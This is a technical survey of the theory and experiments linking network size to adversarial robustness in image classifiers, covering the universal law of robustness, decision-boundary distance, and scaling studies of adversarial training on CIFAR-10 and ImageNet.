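Intuitively, n points in a d-dimensional ball cannot all be much more than n^(−1/d) apart, so some must be close together when n is exponentially large in d. When labels are noisy, close neighbours often have different labels, and a function that fits them must be steep however many parameters it has.

For images, this bound is too weak to matter in practice. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is only 1.004. Raising it to 10 would take 10^d examples, which is ten billion even if the data had only ten dimensions.

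Wu, Huang and Zhang conclude that very large datasets can hurt robustness, and suggest using less data or adding coordinates that spread the inputs out. This advice makes sense only if the model has to fit the noise, since a model that stops fitting at the noise level avoids this bound too. They also prove that for some distributions, a learner restricted to a constant L needs exponentially many examples in d to do well on new inputs, so using less data could make matters worse.

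### Four intermediate cases

In a preprint, Peter weakens one assumption at a time and keeps the factor d. His four proofs follow the same steps as the proof of the original law. Below, P is p times the logarithmic factor from the grid, plus a small term for the allowed probability of failure.

| Original assumption | Weaker assumption | Effect on the bound for L | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
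| Gaussian-type concentration | exponential concentration | none | P ≤ 61n |
| the same constant c for every part of a mixture | a different constant for each part | uses the average constant instead of the largest | more examples if the constants are very unequal |
| one output | K outputs | smaller by a factor of √K | none |
| independent examples | inputs from a stationary Markov chain | none | P ≤ nη√γ/2,709 |

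A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each input depends on the past only through the previous input. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for chains in which the influence of past inputs fades faster.

The result for mixtures is useful if some kinds of image vary much more than others. Suppose 90% of the inputs come from parts with c = 1 and 10% from a part with c = 100. The bound is proportional to 1/√c, so using the average c of 10.9 instead of the maximum of 100 roughly triples it.

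The two limits on p are more restrictive than they appear. Under exponential concentration, a smooth function is far from its average more often than under isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke noted that their method then gives a weaker law, with L of order n√d/p. Peter recovers √(nd/p), but only for p up to 61n. At that limit, √(nd/p) is 3.6 for MNIST's 784 dimensions, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore suggests that a smooth fit to such data needs p above 61n, but cannot show that the fit needs 784n. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, though perhaps not this one. A corollary extends the result to suitably scaled log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm, with a further factor that grows very slowly with d.

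Because η and γ are at most 1, the theorem for Markov chains covers only classes with at most n/2,709 parameters, where n is the number of examples. It therefore doesn't address whether a smooth fit needs nd parameters.

### Scores and decisions

Rescaling a classifier's score changes L but none of its decisions. L is therefore a poor measure of how far the inputs are from a change of label, unless the loss fixes the scale of the score. Squared error is one of the losses that do this.

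Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025), in *A Direct Proof of a Unified Law of Robustness for Bregman Divergence Losses*, extended the law to many other losses that fix the scale of the output. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ. The loss for predicting v when the label is y is

φ(y) − φ(v) − φ′(v)·(y − v)

which is the gap at y between φ and its tangent at v. Taking φ(v) = v² gives the squared error (y − v)², and other choices give common classification losses. For all of them, the average loss splits into an unavoidable part due to noise and a part that depends on how far the prediction is from the average label. "Below the noise level" therefore keeps its meaning.

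Their law also covers models with several outputs. According to Peter, their bound on L shrinks by a factor of K, the number of outputs, and the number of examples it requires for squared error grows like K³. His own bound for squared error shrinks only by a factor of √K, which for 1,000 classes is about 32 instead of 1,000.

The law also depends on how smoothness is measured. Bubeck and Sellke point out that it fails for the average squared slope, because a function can fit noisy labels with narrow bumps that take up almost none of the space and still be nearly flat at a typical input. Two-layer networks also show no trade-off between size and smoothness when smoothness is measured by the Barron norm, which is computed from the network's weights.

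### Distance to the decision boundary

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues replace L with a quantity that depends only on the decisions. For a classifier f, let D(f) be the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest input that f labels differently. Their main theorem applies to a finite class of N classifiers, with log N at least n. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class achieves on new data. With high probability, every f whose training error is below R − η satisfies

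D(f) ≤ (constant/η)·√( c·log N / (nd) )

apart from another term that is small when d is large. If log N is about n, D(f) is at most of order 1/√d, or about 0.036 for MNIST's dimensions with c = 1. A constant average distance requires log N to be of order nd.

The proof turns the classifier into a smooth function. It gives each input's distance to the boundary a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. This signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1. The proof then replaces the classifier's jump from −1 to +1 with a ramp that starts at distance D/2 on one side of the boundary and ends at D/2 on the other. The ramp has Lipschitz constant 2/D, so the earlier argument for smooth functions applies to it.

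The ramp differs from the classifier only at inputs within D/2 of the boundary. The average distance is D, and isoperimetry makes large deviations from it rare, so the share of such inputs is at most

2·exp( −d·D² / (8c) )

For d = 784, c = 1 and D = 0.5, this is about five in a hundred billion.

The argument needs mild regularity conditions, such as a path-connected set of possible inputs. Without them, von Berg and colleagues prove only that D is at most of order log N/(n√d). Keeping the distance D constant then requires log N to be of order n√d instead of nd.

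In this law, R replaces the noise level. R includes errors that arise because the class is too limited, so the law can apply even if the labels contain no noise. But if a small class contains a classifier that is right on all new inputs, R is zero and the law doesn't apply. The law therefore cannot show that a classifier with no errors must be large to be robust.

D also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no decision boundary, so no perturbation can change its output. Because D is an average, it can also hide fragile inputs when the data are a mixture. If half the inputs are 2 away from the boundary and the other half lie almost on it, D is still about 1.

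The restriction to finite classes is fairly mild, because storing p weights as 32-bit numbers makes the class finite, and its size N then satisfies log N at most about 22p. The theorem also covers networks whose units switch abruptly between 0 and 1, which have no meaningful Lipschitz constant.

Continuous weights cause a different problem because nearby weights can give opposite decisions. For example, changing the single weight w in the score w·tanh(x) from 0.001 to −0.001 barely affects the score but reverses almost every decision. A grid of weights therefore doesn't approximate the decisions, even though each classifier has just one boundary point and nearly all inputs may be far from it.

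For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average of |g(x)|/L, where g is the score and L its Lipschitz constant. Rescaling g leaves this ratio unchanged. The sign of g cannot change within distance |g(x)|/L of x, so the average is at most D. They prove a similar law for this average, with an extra logarithm.

This version is weaker evidence about robustness, because steepness far from the data lowers the ratio without moving the decision boundary closer to the inputs. The law for infinite classes limits the robustness that a global Lipschitz constant can guarantee, but the classifier may be much more robust than that.

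### Wider networks under ordinary training

Von Berg and colleagues also measured how D changes with network width. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 128 to 2,048 units per layer, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with widths from 128 to 1,024. All the networks they compared reached at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate D, they attacked each input with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 2 and recorded the smallest one that changed the network's answer.

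D rose with width in fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, convolutional networks, and MNIST networks with abruptly switching units. In the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, both D and the average of |g(x)|/L levelled off as width increased. Weight norms followed test accuracy less closely than either of these measures did.

These results agree with the direction of the law but don't test its formula. The widest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million weights, well below nd. The law allows D to keep growing until the number of weights reaches about nd, but it doesn't guarantee that training will make D grow. Von Berg and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the ideal classifier's own finite distance to its boundary. These networks classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they were far from ideal, though von Berg and colleagues suggest they may have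 been near the best that fully connected networks can do.

One of their smaller experiments suggests another reason for the rise. They trained four-layer networks on a linear classification task with Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions. When the inputs had a small variance, D again rose with width and then levelled off. But even the narrowest of these networks can represent a linear classifier with 785 parameters, which is enough to solve the task. If the labels had no noise, the law does not explain why the narrow networks had a smaller D, and the rise must have come from how training behaves at different widths. Something similar could be happening on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

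With a larger variance, the inputs no longer satisfied isoperimetry with a moderate constant, and D instead rose and fell irregularly and declined in the widest networks. Von Berg and colleagues caution that confirming this would take a broader range of widths and more complex datasets.

### Robust error on new inputs

The universal law connects training error, L and the number of parameters, but experiments usually measure robust accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between these quantities a "fantastic open problem". The preprint *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves one link using squared error.

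Suppose f has training error E, and an adversary may move each input by up to δ in the ℓ2 norm. Each move changes the output by at most Lδ, so the average squared error on the attacked training examples is at most

(√E + Lδ)²

On new inputs, even the error without an attack is at least σ², because nothing can predict the noise. If E is at most σ² − η, attacked new inputs therefore have an average squared error that exceeds the one on attacked training examples by at least

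σ² − ( √(σ² − η) + Lδ )²

This is positive whenever Lδ is less than σ − √(σ² − η).

Wu, Huang and Zhang cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most widely used datasets are wrong. With labels of +1 and −1, flipping 3.3% of otherwise predictable labels gives σ² ≈ 0.128. If a function with L = 2 fits every training label exactly and δ = 0.1, its squared error under attack is at most 0.04 on the training set but at least 0.128 on new data. So a smooth function can fit the training set exactly and still have a larger error under attack on new inputs than on the training inputs.

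This gap doesn't depend on the adversary. The new-data error of 0.128 comes from label noise alone, and the same function has a gap of at least 0.128 without any attack. The result shows that ordinary overfitting carries over to robust error, but it doesn't explain why adversarially trained networks lose so much more robust accuracy than standard accuracy on new images.

More and colleagues ask whether considering attacks changes the lower bound on L. Replacing the value of f at each input with the highest value f takes within δ of that input gives one new function, and using the lowest value gives another. Both have Lipschitz constant at most L, and the worst squared error of f under attack is the larger of their two ordinary squared errors. The class of attacked errors is therefore at most about twice as complex as the class of ordinary errors, and the lower bound on L stays of order n^(1/d).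 However, the bound depends on δ when they consider only functions with a small robust error.

This theorem doesn't establish how many parameters a model needs for low robust error on new data, because n^(1/d) doesn't involve p. It also doesn't show that low robust error requires a small L, a working assumption Bubeck and Sellke made when they compared their law with experiments.

### Enough parameters, but no robustness

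The universal law gives the number of parameters necessary for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke's bump functions show that some class with about nd parameters contains a smooth fit, but another class of the same size may not contain one, and training may not find a smooth fit even if one exists.

In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) examined two models simple enough to analyse after training. In a random features model, the first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. In a neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, training can adjust all the weights, but the output is a linear function of those adjustments. The NTK model approximates a wide network whose weights move only slightly during training.

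As Peter summarises their results, the trained random features model is not robust, however many parameters it has. The NTK model becomes robust once p is of order nd, provided the activation function is even, giving the same output for t and −t. Both results use a measure of sensitivity to input changes that differs from L.

Parameter count alone therefore cannot predict whether a trained model will be robust. The random features result is about the function that training finds, so it doesn't prove that the class contains no robust function. A wide enough random features model can approximate a broad range of functions, possibly including smooth ones that fit the same data, but training may find a different one.

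## How robust accuracy changes with network size in adversarial training

Researchers usually measure how network size affects robustness by training deeper or wider versions of one design against the same attack and comparing their robust accuracy on test images. Larger networks usually do better, but the gains are modest. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a network with seven times as many parameters had robust accuracy two to three percentage points higher. Extra data and better training methods have often produced larger gains without changing the network's size.

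### Networks too small to learn under attack

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues varied network size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units. They kept doubling these numbers and trained each network in three ways: on ordinary images, against a one-step attack, and against PGD. On MNIST, the adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the distance Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST classes, this gives a robustness ratio of about 0.81, much harsher than the usual 0.29 for CIFAR-10.

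Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. This kind of adversarial training can lead to a constant answer because it minimizes cross-entropy loss on attacked images only. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that always gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever the adversary does. A network that gives the correct digit a probability of 99% on an ordinary image but only 1% under attack would have a higher loss on the attacked image, ln 100, or about 4.6.

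Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network's small capacity, but it shows only that training found nothing better than a constant answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already warned in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that training may not find the robust functions a deep network can represent.

Larger networks had lower loss on the attacked training images. This loss reflects capacity more directly than test accuracy does, because it measures how well a network fits the images it trains on. A larger MNIST network, with 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units, reached 98.8% standard accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy under the strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, a residual network (one that adds each block's output to its input) ten times wider than the usual design reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy.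 With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% standard accuracy.

At these large radii, networks trained against the one-step attack had no robustness to PGD, whatever their size. After ordinary training, however, larger networks resisted one-step attacks better than smaller ones. In experiments by von Berg and colleagues, the distance to the decision boundary similarly grew with width.

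### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested how depth affects robust accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers, letting the adversary change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. They then tested the networks with a 2,000-step PGD attack that pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong category.

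| Layers | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

(In their text, Xie and Yuille give the deepest network a standard accuracy of 68.7% instead of 67.2%.)

In adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points. In ordinary training, it raised standard accuracy by only 0.5 points. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks usually considered deep are still shallow for adversarial training, and cited Nakkiran's work as theoretical support.

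The gain from depth was about five times as large in adversarial training as in ordinary training when measured in percentage points, but less than twice as large when measured as the share of errors removed. After ordinary training, the 152-layer network already classified 78.9% of images correctly, so a gain of 0.5 points removed about 2.4% of its errors. In adversarial training, the gain of 2.4 points removed about 4.2% of the errors under attack.

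Increasing the depth of adversarially trained networks from 152 to 338 layers also raised their accuracy on unattacked images by 3.3 points, more than it raised their accuracy under attack. Some of the extra benefit of depth therefore comes from correcting ordinary errors, which adversarial training leaves more of.

Other changes mattered about as much as depth. For the 152-layer network, training against 30 PGD steps instead of 10 gained 3.0 points. Changing batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over a group of images, also gained 3.0 points. For the last ten epochs (passes through the training data), Xie and Yuille instead used the fixed averages that the network would later use on test images.

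The accuracies in the table probably overstate robust accuracy, because the adversary had to make the network predict one particular category out of 1,000, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

### Depth and width on CIFAR-10

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied depth and width together in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They used Wide ResNets, which are residual networks described by their number of layers and a multiplier for the number of filters per layer. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 layers, a multiplier of 10, and 36 million parameters. The largest network they compared, WRN-46-20, has about 262 million parameters, calculated from its design.

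Each network was trained twice, once on the CIFAR-10 photographs alone and once with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The ℓ∞ perturbation radius was 8/255. Each cell below gives robust accuracy without and then with the extra images.

| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
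| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network beats the smallest by 2.4 points without the extra images and by 2.7 with them. Ten repeats of the smallest network varied by only about 0.2 points, much less than the overall trend. Differences of a few tenths between neighbouring cells may be noise, because Gowal and colleagues trained only two networks for each of the other settings and kept the one that did better on separate validation images.

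Robust accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 both have a little under 150 million, but the deeper WRN-46-15 scores 0.96 points higher without the extra images and 0.66 points higher with them. Increasing the 28-layer network's width factor from 15 to 20 adds almost 80% more parameters but makes no difference without the extra images. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, because the weights of its additional units can be set to zero. If it does no better, either the narrower network already had enough capacity or training failed to use the extra capacity.

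In these experiments, most of the benefit of size was better classification in general. If size mattered mainly for robustness, the gap between standard and robust accuracy should have narrowed as networks grew. Without extra images, the gap was 34 points for both the smallest and the largest network, because standard accuracy also rose by 2.4 points. Of the images that a network classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly under attack rose only from 60% to 61%. In Xie and Yuille's experiment, the gap was 19.9 points at 152 layers and 20.5 at 638. With the extra CIFAR-10 images, it narrowed slightly, from 32.5 to 30.9 points.

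### Better training at the same size

For the smallest network, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points, about three times as much as multiplying the parameters by seven. Changes to the training method also added up. One was TRADES, a loss function that adds together

ordinary loss at x + β · (largest change in the network's predictions within δ of x)

where β sets how much weight robustness gets, and the change is a divergence between two sets of predicted probabilities. The first term rewards accuracy on the unaltered image, and the second rewards giving nearby images the same answer. TRADES gained 1.1 points for WRN-28-10 without extra images. Another change was weight averaging, which tests the network with a running average of its weights instead of their latest values. This gained about 1.4 points.

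Gowal and colleagues combined these methods with a smoother activation function and larger batches. Without extra images, the robust accuracy of WRN-34-20, which has 186 million parameters, rose from 52.91% to 56.82%. Moving to WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, added only 0.3 points.

The original WRN-34-20 reached 52.91% robust accuracy, almost four points less than a later network of the same size. Its size therefore allowed a higher accuracy, and the training method was at least part of the reason it fell short. Any robust accuracy measured in such an experiment is likewise a lower bound on what a network of that size can achieve, and nobody knows how far below the true limit it lies.

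The results with extra images support the same point even more strongly. WRN-28-10 reached 58.4% with extra images and the original training method, while WRN-70-16 reached only 57.2% without extra images, despite the better method and seven times as many parameters. Size still helped when networks had both extra images and the combined method. WRN-28-10 then reached about 62.8%, and WRN-70-16 reached 65.88%.

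Comparing network sizes also requires a strong test attack. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART, a loss function that treats misclassified and correctly classified examples differently. It scored 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack but only 60.63% under their stronger set of attacks. Xie and Yuille saw a larger drop in a 152-layer network trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, from 56.2% accuracy under 10 PGD steps to 20.9% under 2,000. Both drops are much larger than the effect of size the researchers were trying to measure.

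### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting can reduce accuracy by more than a larger network increases it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rice and colleagues, it reduced accuracy by 8.2 points, more than three times the gain that Gowal and colleagues got from their largest network.

Gowal and colleagues therefore stopped early in all their comparisons. They measured robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images during training and kept the weights that scored highest. Even so, doubling the training length lowered robust accuracy, by 0.64 points without extra images (from 200 to 400 epochs) and by 1.43 points with them (from 400 to 800 epochs).

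Weight averaging makes the exact stopping time matter less. Without it, robust accuracy peaked briefly, shortly after the second cut in the learning rate, but with averaging it stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs. Infrequent checks were therefore less likely to miss the best weights.

According to Gowal and colleagues, Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had higher robust accuracy despite robust overfitting. Size can thus help on new images even when a network already fits its training images robustly. In such cases, the extra size could give the network more capacity to be robust on new images, or help training find a better solution among the many that fit, but it is not needed to fit the training set.

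Overfitting also complicates comparisons of network sizes at the end of a fixed training schedule. If one network's robust accuracy peaks earlier than another's, the difference in their final scores reflects both their sizes and how long each has been overfitting.

### 320 networks and a power law for computation

To find out how far more computation could improve robustness, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They used four sizes of Wide ResNet, from 36 to 266 million parameters, and varied five other things:

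- the activation function (two choices);
- the loss (plain adversarial training or TRADES);
- the number of attack steps during training (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10);
- the schedule (100 epochs, or 400 with weight averaging);
- the data (with or without a million synthetic images from a generative model).

The networks were tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A statistical model trained on part of the results predicted the robust accuracy of the remaining networks well from their settings. The most useful predictors were whether training used synthetic images, the choice of loss, and the number of parameters. The choice of loss and weight averaging made a large difference when training used no synthetic images. Adding synthetic images made those choices matter less and network size matter more.

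Debenedetti and colleagues then sorted the networks by the computation that training took, picked the most robust one in each of 19 ranges, and fitted

robust accuracy = C · (computation)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which takes a network from 60% to about 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take about five million times the computation. This figure is very rough because the exponent is printed to only one significant digit. If the exponent were 0.015, the upper limit of what rounds to 0.01, the factor would be about 30,000.

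The forecast failed in 2024, when another group reached 73.71% on the same benchmark with far less than five million times the computation. That group trained on up to 300 million different synthetic images, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million. The exponent of 0.01 describes the gain from extra computation only within a narrow set of methods and with the amount of data nearly fixed.

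Debenedetti and colleagues also argue that extra computation helps standard training much more than adversarial training. They rely on earlier work for this comparison because they did not train a matching set of ordinary networks. Accuracies near 100% would also give a small exponent, since they have little room to rise.

They also tried to reproduce a published robust accuracy of 63.58% for a WRN-70-16 but reached only 59.92%, although they had followed the published settings and checked their code. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the whole effect of network size in Gowal and colleagues' table, so comparing a small network from one laboratory with a large one from another can be very misleading.

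### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported the 73.71% result in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Across 238 training runs, they varied network size and the number and quality of training images. The Wide ResNets they used for fitting had 6 to 316 million parameters. Most of these networks trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and, with rare exceptions, used each image only once.

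Bartoldson and colleagues used seven versions of the synthetic data and measured the quality of each by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. A lower FID means a closer match, and the seven versions ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

With p parameters and n images seen in training, they fitted the loss on attacked test images by

loss = 6.69/p^0.24 + B/n^0.23 + E

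The loss here is TRADES with β = 5. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with infinitely many images. Both E and B depend on image quality:

E = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16, B = 9.89·(1 + FID)^(−0.28)

Worse images raise the floor E. They also lower B, so adding more of them helps less. For the best generator, with an FID of 1.65, E is 0.56 and B is about 7.5.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into robust accuracy with a straight line that fitted their networks closely:

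robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The table applies these formulas to images from the best generator. The "unlimited" entries and those for a billion parameters or images are extrapolations.

| Parameters p | 10 million images | 100 million | 1 billion | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 million | 64% | 70% | 73% | 78% |
| 316 million | 65% | 71% | 74% | 79% |
| 1 billion | 66% | 72% | 75% | 80% |
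| Unlimited | 70% | 76% | 79% | 84% |

Doubling the parameters reduces the first term by about 15%, which raises the robust accuracy of a network with 300 million parameters by around 0.7 points. With 100 million training images, an infinitely large network would be only about five points more accurate than one with 316 million parameters.

The formula also agrees fairly well with Gowal and colleagues' experiment, which used a different training method and far fewer images. For an increase from 36 million to 262 million parameters, the formula gives a gain of 2.9 points, while they measured gains of 2.4 and 2.7. This is some evidence that the effect of size isn't specific to one training method.

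The formula adds separate terms for size and data, so it assumes that a larger network helps by the same amount regardless of the number of images. But Debenedetti and colleagues found that size mattered more once they added synthetic images.

### How to divide computation between size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues found that a training run takes close to 7,822·p·n operations, compared with a common estimate of 6·p·n for language models. Much of the difference comes from convolutional layers, which apply each weight at many positions in an image. Adversarial training also multiplies the computation per step by about nine, because their adversarial step, with ten rounds of PGD, takes as much computation as running the network forward 27 times, compared with about three times for an ordinary step.

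A fixed budget therefore fixes the product p·n. Making the network 1% larger means using about 1% fewer images, which lowers the size term by about 0.24% and raises the data term by about 0.23%. This trade is worthwhile as long as the size term is noticeably larger than the data term, so the best split makes the two terms nearly equal. The best p is proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.48, and the best n to the budget raised to the power 0.52. With ten times the computation, the network should be about three times as large and the number of images slightly more than three times as large.

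By this standard, the previous record network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. According to the formula, a network of that size should be trained on roughly a billion images, far more than were used. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%.

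Their best network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy. The formula gives about 74% robust accuracy for this network size and number of images.

A small network can also make up for its size with more training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network from its best size, and adding enough images to keep the same loss, takes only about 10% more computation. In this range, networks of different sizes can reach the same robust accuracy.

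The best split also depends on image quality. In a separate analysis, which followed the lowest loss at each level of computation, the best network size grew as computation to the power 0.73 for the worst images and 0.56 for much better ones. Extra images of poor quality soon stop helping, so enlarging the network becomes the better use of computation. An experiment with poor data can therefore make robustness seem to depend mainly on network size.

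### Why the predicted accuracy stops near 90%

For perfect synthetic images, with an FID of 0, the floor E is 0.48. The straight line then gives a robust accuracy of 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%, a ceiling that neither a larger network nor more images would raise. With the best generator they had, the ceiling is 84%. A third version of their analysis, which uses a more complicated formula for image quality, gives an E of 0.52, lowering the ceiling for perfect images to about 87%.

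These are long extrapolations from networks that correctly classified less than three quarters of attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting near the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of these images, and the three people then classified the originals. On average, the people's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the altered images. If we assume that people would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

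Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 altered images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some were unrecognisable, and others appeared to show something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. Excluding the invalid images raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The match between 90% and 90.46% is suggestive but could be partly luck. The human figure comes from three people who knew the research. The attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further. The fitted floor may also include errors unrelated to invalid images, such as errors caused by a weakness of all Wide ResNets or of this training method.

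The ceiling of 90% is better understood as a limit for classifiers that agree with people about what an image shows than as a limit for every possible classifier. CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart that the distance formula can be robust on the dataset at nearly the same radius. It would still label an altered horse "horse" when people now see a dog, because it depends on the stored images rather than on what people see. If this interpretation is right, adding parameters cannot remove the ceiling, and some of the remaining robust error is not evidence of too little capacity.

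### Capacity or training

Even a well-controlled comparison between network sizes changes more than capacity. If a small and a large network train for the same number of epochs, the large one uses more computation. Gowal and colleagues' smallest network took about an hour and a half to train without extra images, while WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 took about five hours. Bartoldson and colleagues could compare networks at equal computation, but then the smaller network trained on more images.

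The training settings may also suit one network size better than another. Gowal and colleagues developed most of theirs on WRN-28-10. When they later trained larger networks with extra images, a different learning-rate schedule worked better, so their table may understate what the larger networks could do. But better methods also bring gains at a fixed size, so the table understates the smaller networks too.

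Training on each image only once prevents the network from memorising images through repetition. But the size term in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula still combines the lowest loss that any choice of p weights could achieve, which is the subject of the capacity hypothesis, with the extra loss left by imperfect training. If larger networks are easier to train, the size term could shrink as p grows because of the extra loss alone.

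The best candidate for a true capacity limit appears in small networks. When Bartoldson and colleagues trained small networks on a very large number of good images, the loss stayed above the formula's prediction. This happened with WRN-28-4, which has 6 million parameters, and they left such runs out of the main fit because the small networks were underfitting. More images would stop helping if a network had run out of capacity, but also if its training had stalled at poor weights. Telling these apart requires another way of finding weights for the same small network, such as distillation from a larger robust one.

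## Small networks that are robust

If a small network fails under adversarial training but another method finds robust weights for it, the training method caused the failure. For a target level of robust accuracy, the representation size is the smallest number of parameters at which some choice of weights reaches the target, and the training size is the smallest number at which a given training method reaches it. The capacity hypothesis is about representation size, but experiments that vary network size measure training size, which is never smaller and may be much larger. Any small robust network puts an upper limit on the representation size, whatever method produced it.

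### Robust weights that ordinary training misses

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, constructed a task that a fairly small network can solve robustly, but ordinary training of a two-layer network doesn't find a robust solution at any width. The inputs form k clusters, each a Gaussian cloud around a centre of length √d. The centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and all inputs in a cluster share a label.

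One ReLU unit per cluster is enough for robustness. If the jth cluster has centre μⱼ and label yⱼ (+1 or −1), the network is

f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ·relu( 4(μⱼ·x)/d − 2 )

At a cluster's centre, its own unit outputs 4 − 2 = 2, while the −2 keeps the other units at zero. Frei and colleagues prove that, on nearly every input, only a perturbation of ℓ2 length greater than √d/8 can change the sign of f. If the centres are exactly at right angles and the clusters have no spread, the network withstands every perturbation shorter than √d/2. The half-separation s is √(d/2), so no classifier of any size could withstand perturbations more than about 1.4 times that long.

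To see what training finds instead, they analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on unaltered inputs. Once the training loss is small enough, the weights keep growing, but their direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise the sum of squared weights, subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

In every such solution, the units that push the output toward the positive class together have large components along the centres of all the positive clusters, and the same holds for the negative class. An adversary can therefore change the output by moving the input a little along every centre at once.

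A linear classifier with score Σⱼ yⱼ(μⱼ·x)/d has the same weakness. It classifies every centre correctly, with a score of +1 or −1, but its slope is √(k/d) because k directions contribute to it. Small changes along these directions add up, as in Nakkiran's vote, so a perturbation of length √(d/k) is enough to bring the score to zero. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, that length is 10, while the robust network withstands perturbations of length up to 50.

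The trained ReLU networks also fail at a radius of order √(d/k), provided each class has a fixed share of the clusters. A single perturbation, with its sign chosen to match the label, makes them misclassify nearly all inputs. This holds for every width, so the failure can't be due to a lack of capacity. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had already proved a similar result for perturbations of the training examples. It assumed that the examples were nearly orthogonal, which requires fewer examples than dimensions.

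The robust network in this task is still larger than an accurate one needs to be. A hyperplane separates nearly all the inputs, so d + 1 parameters are enough for accuracy, while a network with one unit per cluster has k(d + 2). Kim and colleagues' argument about the first layer can be adapted to show that some of this increase is necessary. Suppose the cluster centres are exactly at right angles and each class has half of them. The output of a first layer with m units depends only on the projection of the input onto m directions. For the network to be robust, this projection must keep centres of opposite classes more than 2δ apart. Their squared distances after projection average at most 2d(m + 1)/k, so m must be greater than ρ²k − 1. With 100 clusters and ρ = 1/2, the network needs at least 25 units. Robustness therefore requires more capacity here, but increasing capacity doesn't make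 ordinary training produce a robust network.

### The same clusters with a different activation

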